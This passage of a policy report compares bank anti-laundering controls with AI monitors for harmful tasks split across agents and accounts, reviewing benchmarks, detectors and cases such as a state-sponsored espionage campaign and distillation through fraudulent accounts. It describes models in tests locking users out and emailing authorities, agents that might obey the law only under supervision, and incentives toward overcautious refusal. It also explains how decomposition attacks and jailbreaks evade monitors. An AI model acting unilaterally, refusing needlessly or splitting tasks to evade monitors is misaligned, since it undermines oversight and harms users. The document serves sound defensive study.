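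2. Each helper's bank encrypts the helper's score and sends it to Bank B. Bank B already knows about the wire, so it learns no new names or payments.
3. Bank B calculates the company's new score without decrypting anything. The encryption method, called Paillier, lets it add encrypted numbers and multiply them by numbers it knows, such as the amounts of the wires. The formula requires nothing else.
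4. Bank B disguises the encrypted result with fresh randomness and sends it to any bank whose customers the company has paid. The banks then repeat the calculation for as many rounds as they have agreed.
5. At the end, the other banks each partly decrypt the company's score, and Bank B completes the decryption. Only Bank B learns the result.

If the company had received money from only one person, Bank B could still work backwards from the final score to that person's score. The banks can reduce this risk by revealing only whether a score is low, medium or high. The method also assumes that every bank follows the procedure honestly.

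### The Dutch test and its costs

Van Egmond and colleagues tested the score on real 2021 data from a few million accounts at one large Dutch bank. They checked whether it could predict which customers the bank's existing systems would flag as unusual. When they used only the share of cash, 15% of the accounts they picked out were ones the bank had flagged. After the scores spread through the network, this precision rose to 40%, while the share of all flagged accounts they caught stayed at 25%. To find 100 flagged accounts, an analyst would have had to review 250 accounts instead of about 670.

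This is more persuasive than another artificial test, but all the data came from one bank, so the test didn't measure what a second bank's records would add. The researchers also compared their scores with the bank's own alerts, not with convictions or confirmed cases. If the bank's existing systems never flagged people like the dealer's helpers, a score that found them would have looked worse.

A separate test of the encrypted version used random data on 200,000 accounts divided among three simulated banks. Two rounds took just under three hours, mostly spent decrypting the results. The time grew in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten million accounts would take about six days at the same speed. That is fast enough for a monthly search but far too slow to stop a payment.

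Newer methods are faster for a single query. *Privacy-Preserving GNN Inference on Financial Transaction Graphs via Homomorphic Encryption* (Bilgi, Mutluergil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a bank query a central server about one of its transactions. The server finds the payments connected to it, collects encrypted details of them from the banks involved, and runs a graph neural network on the encrypted data. Only the bank that sent the query can decrypt the answer. In a test on artificial data, a query took 5.31 seconds on one consumer graphics card, not counting encryption by the banks and communication between them. The encrypted and unencrypted versions gave the same result for 99.25% of 2,000 transactions.

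Aurora's researchers had found it unworkable to encrypt all their data this way because the encrypted files were too large. The newer method avoids this problem by encrypting only a small part of the network for each question. But it has to show the server which coded accounts paid one another, which is sensitive information. The bank also needs a suspicion to prompt each question, unless it checks every transaction. At the method's best bulk speed of 1.65 seconds per transaction, checking a million payments a day would take about 20 graphics cards.

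### Sharing a model instead of a score

Federated learning usually takes less computation than encrypted calculation because banks exchange only the model. A coordinator sends every bank the same model, each bank trains it on its own records, and the coordinator averages the changes and sends out the improved version. They repeat this until the model stops improving.

Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, tested this with researchers from the chipmaker NVIDIA and several large banks. They created five artificial banks with 200,000 payments each, and gave each bank a different mix of fraud. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only when precision (*P*) and the catch rate (*R*) are both high:

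F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Models that each bank trained alone had an average score of 0.643. The shared model scored 0.903, close to the 0.925 of a model trained on all the data in one place. A trained model can still reveal information about its training records, so the researchers also tried adding random noise during training. In a longer run, the score fell from 0.920 without noise to 0.879 with moderate privacy protection and 0.791 with strong protection.

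The shared model did better mainly because it learned about frauds that a particular bank had never encountered. That helps a bank recognise a fraudulent payment it can already see, but Bank A still wouldn't know what the student's accomplices deposited elsewhere, so the test provides little evidence about detecting split schemes.

Other tests have similar strengths and weaknesses. In a test with 13 institutions, Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, found that a shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a single institution's model. The test used ten million artificial transactions, and Swift planned a second phase with real ones. According to *Keep Compliance in a Pseudonymous World* (2026), a shared model trained in an earlier study on real transactions from five Japanese banks found fraud that individual banks had missed.

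Banks may be able to fill in some of the missing links from their own records. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) points out that both banks record a payment between them, so each can estimate what an outside account is doing from its payments to and from the bank's own customers. The researchers divided an artificial payment network into between 4 and 32 parts and trained shared models on it. Using these payments produced the largest improvement, even though each part held only about a quarter to a third of an outside account's activity.

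The next most useful step was to share how many payments each account had received and made. A model with these counts was often as accurate as one with all the data. If Bank B told Bank A that the kitchen company had received five payments and made one, Bank A could wonder how the company paid its suppliers. Sharing much more detail helped only in some cases. In separate tests, the noise needed to protect that detail removed its benefit, while a payment count with noise added kept about 90% of its value under strong privacy protection.

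This suggests that banks could get much of the benefit of pooling without a giant shared database, although Losavio and colleagues have not tested their method on real banks. The method also relies on payments between the accounts. Until the helpers send their wires on Friday, no payments link their ten deposits, so none of these network methods can connect them without some other shared detail.

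### Why the models need confirmed cases

Hertha also tested unsupervised models, which look for unusual accounts without learning from known examples. With only the payment system's data, these found 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% for models trained on labelled cases. Between 92% and 95% of the accounts they flagged were honest, because rare behaviour is usually innocent.

The trained models also did much better on new types of scheme, finding 31% of the accounts involved compared with 5%. Schemes apparently have enough in common for a model to apply what it learned from old ones to new ones. A pool of transactions with no record of which accounts turned out to be criminal may therefore be of little use.

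BIS proposes a feedback loop between the banks and the payment system's operator. The operator flags an account, and the customer's bank compares the flag with its own information and investigates if necessary. The bank then reports its findings to the operator, which retrains the model. Ideally the bank would report more than a yes or no, since "we closed the account" and "we found invoices for every payment" should give the model different training information.

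SAR secrecy makes this harder in the United States because it limits what a bank could tell the operator. Court verdicts may also come too late to train the model on current methods.

A model trained on the customers banks have reported in the past would repeat the banks' mistakes. Suppose 1,000 customers are launderers and the banks have reported 100 of them. The training data would then label the other 900 as honest. If those 900 were mostly people with small deposits and ordinary jobs, the model would learn to treat such customers as safe.

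Tracing could correct some of these labels. BIS describes software that starts from an account with a confirmed link to crime and searches outwards through its payments. The five helpers would be labelled as honest customers in the training data until police proved that the kitchen company was a front. Investigators could then use the company's bank records to find all five and correct their labels.

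## Suspicion rules for individual AI agents

An AI agent working on one piece of a split scheme is in much the same position as the teller who takes one of the dealer's deposits. The agent has its instructions, any files the user provides and the results of the tools it uses. In the earlier password example, the agent that drafts a notice about a new payroll system may have only a two-line request and the company's logo.

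An agent lacks most of the information a bank uses to judge a customer, although a written task usually contains more information than a cash deposit. A user who uploads a list labelled "targets", for example, reveals a lot.

| | Bank | Single AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | The bank checks it when the account opens | Usually whatever the user says |
| History | Years of transactions and a profile of expected activity | Usually the current session |
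| Standard for suspicion | A legal test, including "reason to suspect" | The developer's training and the deploying organisation's instructions |
| Protection for reporting | Customers cannot successfully sue over a SAR | No equivalent law |
| Where reports go | FinCEN | No general equivalent |

A per-agent suspicion rule requires a single agent to act when its own task shows red flags. In the four main versions, the agent refuses, asks questions, reports to the organisation that deploys it, or reports to an outside authority.

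### Refusing a task or asking what it is for

Under a refusal rule, the agent declines a task that itself contains a red flag, such as a request for a login page that imitates a well-known bank's. Refusing prevents the harm, whereas a SAR usually comes after it. Refusing also takes no reviewer time and shares no private data.

The rule does little against a split scheme, because most of its pieces contain no red flag. Even when an agent refuses correctly, the user can take that piece to another agent, which has no record of the refusal. In the Loomis Fargo case, the second bank's refusal only sent the customer away, but the bank also filed a SAR that the FBI could connect with the first bank's.

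An agent can instead ask what a task is for when it has both a common innocent use and a harmful one. It could ask who will receive the payroll notice and who approved it. An honest user can answer in seconds, and the answer may help the agent write a better notice. IRS agents usually skipped this step and seized money before speaking to its owner.

Asking the user for an explanation has limited value because the agent often cannot check the answer. A bank can compare a customer's explanation with invoices and past transactions, but each of the four agents in the password scheme may have only the user's word. Each piece of the scheme has a plausible innocent purpose, so all four agents could receive satisfactory answers. An agent that works unattended for hours may also have nobody to ask, or may take its instructions from another agent that has only part of the plan.

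In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks. The company said, "These limits apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Ignoring the user's reason makes sense if the model cannot tell a historian from someone posing as one, but it means real historians also get less detail.

### Ten million tasks a day

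An agent can also report a red flag to the organisation that deploys it, which may be the AI company or a business that uses its model. A report can rest on weaker evidence than a refusal, because the agent can keep working while a person investigates. The organisation has information that the agent lacks, such as payment details and the account's age, and it can suspend the user.

Suppose a company's agents handle 10 million tasks a day, of which 100 belong to split schemes. The agents report 50% of those 100 tasks and 0.1% of the rest. The company then receives 50 true reports and about 10,000 false ones each day, so about 0.5% of the reports are correct.

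| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | True reports a day | False reports a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | about 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | about 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1 | about 10,000 | 0.001% |

The last row is for pieces that look exactly like honest tasks. The company would then receive one true report every ten days.

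If each report takes five minutes to review, the 10,050 reports in the first row require about 105 people working eight-hour days. A large AI company could afford that. But each reviewer would read about 96 reports a day and see a true one roughly every other day. That report might flag a request for a payroll notice, and the reviewer would probably dismiss it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm the people who check them.

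If only 0.5% of flagged tasks are harmful, refusing all of them makes sense only if stopping a harmful task does at least 200 times as much good as refusing an honest one does harm. That may be true of help with a weapon, but it is less likely for one part of an ordinary fraud, especially when the user can get the same part from another agent. An agent needs much weaker evidence to ask the user a question than to refuse, as a bank does with its customers.

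### How well monitors detect split tasks

The 50% catch rate is invented, but there is some evidence on what monitors can do. Pramod and colleagues tested them on the 582 harmful task sequences described earlier and 583 harmless ones. The original sequences contained only the user's messages, so the researchers used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to write the agent's replies and simulate the results of its tools.

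Their full benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. In some, harmless requests separate the harmful pieces, and in others the agent refuses. Another 2,828 involve prompt injection, in which an instruction hidden in a tool result, such as an email, directs the agent to do something the user never asked for.

The monitors gave each message they checked a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and flagged a conversation when the score reached a threshold. The researchers allowed them to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. They then measured the catch rate and how often the first flag came at the right time, defined as from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carried out the user's overall goal.

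| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful split-task conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that the monitor first extracts from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

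These results are for Gemma 4 acting as the monitor. The monitor in the first row, which is closest to a per-agent rule, scored a surprisingly good 78%. However, the agents in these transcripts often did something openly harmful before the conversation ended, which a monitor can recognise without seeing the rest. In one transcript, the agent collected passwords, logged in with them and emailed stolen data to the attacker. If separate agents handled the pieces, only one of them might ever take such a step, so the 78% is weak evidence of how often a monitor would catch the others.

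Most badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. Of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected, one came in a conversation that had contained nothing harmful up to that point. An early flag would do little damage if it only triggered a question, but a refusal would often punish a user for something the agent had not yet done.

Monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations on most models when the agent had refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. A bank would treat them differently, since its reporting duty covers attempted transactions as well as completed ones. A person refused by one agent may try another, so a record of the attempt could be among the most useful evidence of a split scheme.

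A false-alarm rate of 10% is far too high for routine use on this scale. If each of the 10 million daily tasks were a conversation like those in the test, a monitor with a 96% catch rate would produce 96 true flags and about a million false ones. The benchmark is too small to measure the monitor's catch rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because one false flag among its 583 harmless conversations is already almost 0.2%.

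Pramod and colleagues also warn that a good result doesn't show whether a monitor would catch an attacker who tries to evade it. Their monitors had an advantage over an agent with only one piece, because they could read every piece in order.

Long sessions make false alarms harder to avoid. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of steps and its errors are independent, an honest session of 500 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a monitor that reads a model's internal activity as the model works, including on harmless sessions as long as 1.02 million tokens (words or parts of words).

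In a separate test of attacks, the same kind of monitor reduced the share that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, a determined user needs only one attempt to work, and 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours still succeeded unflagged at least once, compared with 77 before monitoring.

### When AI companies refer users to the police

Under the fourth rule, an agent reports to an outside authority, such as the police or a regulator, when it finds strong evidence of a serious crime. This is most useful when the deploying organisation is the criminal, because a report to its managers would achieve nothing. When a scheme is split across agents, however, they may all lack strong evidence. One agent might know only that someone ordered a payroll notice, which would be of little use to the police.

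At OpenAI, people rather than models decide whether to call the police. The process in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) resembles a bank's:

1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained staff review it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag or ban the user.
3. Staff investigate cases that suggest serious real-world harm in more depth.
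4. OpenAI notifies the police if conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

This standard is much narrower than a bank's duty, which extends to unexplained transactions whether or not anyone is in danger. Under OpenAI's published rule, the password thief would probably lose the account but not be referred to the police.

An earlier case tested the rule. Canadian police alleged that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the suspect's account the previous June without telling the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's account of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says that about a dozen employees had reviewed the activity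 and some had wanted to contact the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account (O'Leary, 2026). The company had since made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It would have referred the account under the new criteria.

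The loosening was only partly a response to the shooting. According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria several months before the February 26 letter. Its promises afterwards were mostly practical, including direct contacts with Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. The April statement still requires an imminent and credible risk, but includes the more flexible criteria.

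The letter also disclosed that the suspect had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who come back, but the company found this account only after the suspect's name became public. Better criteria for judging a single account would not have helped OpenAI find it sooner.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027, but has not promised to publish the error rates or referral counts that outsiders would need to judge the system.

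One of the two cases OpenAI cited involves a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his son and attacking police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities there held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Whether or not the accusation is true, a police referral can harm a person far more than a suspicious activity report (SAR) that nobody reads, so a referral needs better evidence.

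AI companies already report apparent child sexual abuse material in large numbers. US law requires online services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and a single image may be enough evidence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the centre in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its police referrals. A clear duty to report and an obvious recipient would probably increase reporting of other crimes too, but they would not make a harmless-looking task any more suspicious.

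The courts may soon add pressure to report. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities about the suspect's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). No court has ever applied the duty at the centre of the case to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). If the province wins, AI companies could face the incentive in Takáts's crying-wolf model, where missing a threat costs a lot and reporting unnecessarily costs little.

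### Models that contact the authorities unprompted

Some models have contacted the authorities in tests without being told to. Anthropic described this behaviour in the May 2025 system card (a published safety report) for its model Claude Opus 4. Testers gave the model access to tools such as email, put it in situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, and told it to act boldly or take initiative. It often locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it found signs of fraud in a drug company's clinical trial and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration.

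*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that the tendency to whistleblow varied widely between model families. Models reported much more often when they were instructed to act morally. They reported less often when they had a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. Whether an agent reports may therefore depend partly on details of its instructions that have nothing to do with the evidence.

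These tests provide little evidence about split schemes, because the researchers put strong evidence of wrongdoing where one agent would find it. Anthropic also warned that the behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. A malicious user could plant false evidence in an honest company's files and let the agent report it. For now, having the agent report to a person who can check the facts seems much safer than letting it contact the authorities directly.

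### Agents that refuse unlawful instructions

Bank staff have a legal standard for suspicion, and some scholars want one for AI agents' own conduct. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes work, especially for governments, should refuse to break the law for the people who direct them. The paper calls an agent that would break the law to serve its user an "AI henchman".

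There are three main arguments for having AI agents refuse to break the law. The first is that human employees have legal duties of their own, so an employer could avoid the law by replacing them with agents that have none. This would be especially dangerous in government, where officials can sometimes refuse an unlawful order but obedient agents would not. The second is that refusal has become technically realistic. Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but current models can read statutes and court decisions. The third is that laws passed by a democracy are a more legitimate guide for an agent than values chosen by an AI company.

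O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law. They do not want agents to obey every law, and accept that an agent might sometimes take a small legal risk. When the law is unclear, the agent could predict how a court would decide, but it would have to leave out improper ways of winning, such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence.

Split schemes are difficult to address because an agent may not know what its task is for. Many offences, including structuring, depend on knowledge or purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could treat an agent as knowing any information it receives while working. Under that rule, an agent that receives the whole password plan knows that the login page is for theft and should refuse to build it. But an agent that receives only the request for a payroll notice knows nothing incriminating, so it can follow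 the law and still contribute to the crime.

The proposal also might not lead agents to report anything. Ordinary people in the United States generally have no duty to report a crime they discover, although banks do. An agent with a person's legal duties could refuse the login page without telling anyone.

Other objections are broader. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawmakers did not write existing laws for small decisions by billions of agents, and that an action may be harmless when a person does it but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. It also doubts that courts can straightforwardly apply concepts such as criminal intent to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer a person's intent from outside evidence. For an agent, that evidence could include its instructions and written reasoning. This seems a good answer when one agent has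 the whole plan, but neither source would reveal a purpose that the user never mentioned.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises the more basic problem that developers may be unable to make legal compliance last. An agent might follow the law when it is likely to be tested and break it when supervision weakens. Banks face a similar risk with their employees. At TD Bank, for example, some employees took gift cards from launderers.

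Scholars have not settled these questions. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) sets out ideas from a meeting of more than forty researchers without trying to present a consensus. The case for having agents refuse plainly unlawful instructions is still strong. Refusal would close off the easiest way to misuse an agent, which is to tell it the whole plan and ask for help, but it would also give criminals another reason to split their plans across agents.

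### Penalising false alarms as well as missed harm

A developer that trains an agent has more control over its incentives than a regulator has over a bank's. Let *M* be the penalty for missing a harmful task, *A* the penalty for flagging an honest one, and *p* the probability that a task is harmful. If training works as intended, the agent follows the same kind of rule as the earlier one for acting against a flagged bank customer, and flags the task when:

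*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If the developer penalises only missed harm, *A* is zero and the agent flags every task with any chance of being harmful, so it will refuse or report almost everything, depending on which rule it follows. If *M* is 99 times *A*, the agent flags only tasks at least 1% likely to be harmful.

A developer can write test tasks with known correct answers and penalise an agent only for its mistakes. Bank regulators can't easily do the same because they rarely learn which suspicious activity reports (SARs) were unnecessary. Excessive refusals should therefore be easier to control than excessive SARs.

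But no choice of penalties lets the agent tell identical tasks apart. Suppose 100,000 users ask for the same payroll notice and one of them is the password thief. Each request has a 0.001% chance of coming from the thief, so the agent would flag the thief only if *M* were at least 99,999 times *A*, and it would then flag the other 99,999 users too. Training can teach the agent to make better use of the evidence in a task, but here the evidence that would identify the thief is outside the task.

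The developer also has to choose *M* and *A*, and outside pressure may distort that choice. Missing a warning before a shooting brings lawsuits and headlines, while 10,000 needless refusals mostly annoy users, so developers have a reason to refuse too often. The risk of losing users to competitors counters this, but if every company responds to the same pressure, lawful customers who match a red flag may have nowhere better to go. Developers should at least publish their rates of missed harm and needless refusals, so that outsiders can tell whether a reduction in missed harm came from better detection or from more refusals.

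### Copies of one model

Banks use different software and employ different people, so a launderer who fools one bank may fail at the next. But a user who finds that one copy of a model accepts a harmful task can expect other copies to accept it too. Suppose a scheme has ten pieces, each handled by a different agent with a 50% chance of flagging it. If the agents' mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one flag would be 99.9%. If the agents always made the same mistakes, they would flag either all ten pieces or none, and the chance would be 50%. Copies of one model are probably somewhere in between.

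Copies of the same model also share false alarms. An honest security firm that a client has hired to test employees with fake phishing emails may find that every copy refuses to help. By contrast, a restaurant owner whose bank wrongly closes their account can hope that another bank will accept them.

Copies have an advantage because a developer can correct them all at once. By contrast, TD Bank went years without adding a monitoring rule, regardless of what other banks learned in that time. When an AI developer discovers that its model misses a red flag, it can retrain the model and update every copy it runs. Before the update, it can replay thousands of old tasks to check whether the correction causes too many new refusals, which a bank cannot do with its tellers.

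A central correction can spread a mistake just as quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge's unusual reading of a law could change the behaviour of every law-following agent. An overcautious update by a developer could do the same. The developer can correct only the failures it hears about, so an agent that refuses a suspicious task without leaving a record makes the next correction harder.

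## Pooling records across AI sessions, accounts and companies

The password thief's four requests look suspicious only when someone reads them together. They are harder to connect when they come from separate accounts than from separate sessions of one account, and hardest when they go to separate companies.

| Where the pieces are | What could link them | Who can link them now |
|---|---|---|
| Several sessions of one user | The user ID | The AI company |
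| Several accounts at one company | Payment methods, devices, IP addresses, timing, similar requests | The AI company, with many errors |
| Several companies | The same details, if companies exchange them | Only companies that agree to share |

At the first level, an AI company has the equivalent of a bank's customer number, except when a business builds its own product on the company's model. All of that business's customers may then appear under one account, so the business has to link each customer's records itself or give the AI company a code for each customer.

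### An inventory for each user

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models with two harmful goals. On average, attempts succeeded 19% of the time when the whole goal was put in one request, and 37% when its parts went to separate sessions. The paper's detector, also called Magnet, keeps an inventory of the harmful components each user has obtained.

1. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. For phishing, these might include a form that captures passwords, an email template and code that sends email.
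2. After each session, a language model reads what the agent produced and marks which components it contains. The result for session *j* is a row of ones and zeros, *v*ⱼ.
3. Magnet combines the rows into the user's inventory *V*, which has a one wherever at least one session had a one: *V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ.
4. If the inventory contains a large enough share of the components for any attack, Magnet flags the user. The company chooses the share.

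Suppose the experts list four components for stealing passwords, and the thief obtains one per session. The inventory, with a 1 for each component obtained, is 1000 after the first session, 1100 after the second and 1110 after the third. A company that flags users at three of the four components would flag the thief before any agent wrote the mailing script.

Magnet ignores the user's explanations. Isak and Dressman reason that anyone can invent a good purpose for a request, but the attack still needs a working login page.

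The paper compares Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other searched all of a user's sessions for the 20 messages that most resembled known harmful components and judged those messages together. Some scenarios were attacks, and the rest were comparison cases taken from real ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates, but its other figures exactly fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 comparison cases. The counts below are calculated from that split.

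| Detector | Attacks caught | Catch rate | Precision | Comparison cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 | 44.6% | 96.2% | 3 (1.8%) |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 72.0% | 94.5% | 7 (4.2%) |
| Magnet | 126 | 75.0% | about 95.5% | 6 (3.6%) |

Looking across sessions clearly helps, since both detectors that did so caught at least 46 more attacks. Magnet caught only five more than the simpler one, which could easily be chance. But its catch rate fell less when the researchers flooded a user's history with copies of one session. Magnet's rate fell from 73% to 66%, while the simpler detector's fell from 59% to 43% because the copies took up its 20 places.

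The precision of 95.5% depends on half the cases being attacks. If a company has a million users and 100 of them are running split schemes, the same rates would produce 75 correct flags and about 35,700 false ones, so only about one flag in 480 would be correct. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only six false alarms, and ordinary users may trigger fewer than failed attackers do. But it would have to be far lower before a company could suspend users based on a flag.

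An inventory that only grows can also produce false alarms. An honest web developer builds login forms, writes email templates and sets up mailing scripts. If each session has an independent 1% chance of producing each of four components, the developer has almost no chance of collecting all four in ten sessions, but the chance is 16% after 100 sessions and 82% after 300. The company could let old entries expire, but it would then miss slower schemes, as a bank does when it counts deposits over only ten days.

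Magnet can find only attacks that experts have broken down in advance. Isak and Dressman also assumed that each attacker used a single account. They suggest linking accounts through payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens or IP addresses, which are harder to multiply than user IDs, but they didn't test this.

### Linking accounts by what they ask for

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes another detector that keeps a history. It stores up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts, out of as many as 400, and a language model judges them together. This worked better than judging prompts separately. When most of the history is harmless, it also works better than keeping a list of recent prompts.

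Some of the same researchers then removed the assumption that the pieces share an account. The monitor in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, groups requests from all users by their content:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Software turns the conversation into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations have similar lists, and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier ones.
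3. The software adds up the highest scores in the cluster. If the total passes a threshold, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together.
4. The language model decides whether to refuse the new request.

Four requests that each score 0.5 might all pass an ordinary monitor, but together they could trigger a review. The language model reads few clusters, so about 99% of requests take almost no extra time.

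Brown and colleagues hid attacks on security exercises among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
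| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Pooling adds roughly ten percentage points, and both monitors do worse as harmless traffic grows. Brown and colleagues say that pooling's advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic is very high. Real traffic would contain far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At the lowest rate in the table, a company handling ten million conversations a day would wrongly refuse 147,000 of them.

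When six people with full knowledge of how the monitor worked spent two months attacking it, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards), an unexpected and encouraging result. People who try to jailbreak a model tend to reuse the same attempt with small changes, even after switching accounts.

Grouping requests by content cannot always show whether one person is behind them. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of a scheme. They may belong to one person who combines the answers, or to three strangers who never meet. If the company's records are identical in both cases, no monitor that relies on those records can tell them apart, however good its software is. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this.

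They also tested ten defences, including an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' design, on 91 tasks, using 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions the attacks needed. No defence stopped the attacks while refusing at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The results seem to differ from Brown and colleagues' mainly because of the harmless traffic. The pieces of an attack stand out among the general programming and web tasks that Brown and colleagues used, but they are hard to pick out among harmless requests for the same functions.

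According to Sun and colleagues, an effective defence needs more than the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, an obstacle to creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers. Banks have had reliable links between identities for decades. An AI company could also check every user's identity, but that would be a heavy burden on the many people who only want help with a letter. It makes more sense to verify only the users who want the riskiest capabilities.

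### How Anthropic found two real campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The group's software divided the intrusions into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, such as scanning for weaknesses and checking passwords. The group's operators told the model that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences.

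Anthropic detected the group's sustained activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations a second.

The case shows that a company can reassemble a split scheme from its own records once it has a lead, as the FBI did after the Loomis Fargo theft. It is weaker evidence that a company would notice a quiet scheme. A handful of the intrusions had already succeeded, and a slower group would have produced a lower volume of requests.

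Anthropic says it notified the authorities and "industry partners", and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. It doesn't say what it told the partners, or whether any of them found the same group among their own users. Anthropic's records covered only the use of Claude.

Links between accounts mattered more in the second case, which involved distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from using it to copy Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A busy programmer could easily reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account.

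| Laboratory | Exchanges | What linked the accounts or identified the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, identical patterns, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its published product plans |

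Most of these signs don't depend on the text of the prompts. A bank would use a link such as a shared payment method, and a company could look for one without reading any conversations. The text also helped. Anthropic gives the example of a bland instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

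In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic decide who was responsible. Anthropic also shared technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. This is the closest AI counterpart to the exchange between Bank A and Bank B, although each company seems to have had its own suspicions.

There is reason to be cautious about Anthropic's conclusions, because the company competes with all three laboratories, supports export controls against China, and didn't include the underlying records in its report. Breaking a company's terms also isn't necessarily a crime. Distillation on this scale requires millions of exchanges, and a method that finds 13 million related requests may not help find the four that the password thief needs.

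### The channels between companies

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main private channel for sharing information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the nonprofit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, which the Forum announced in March 2025 (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

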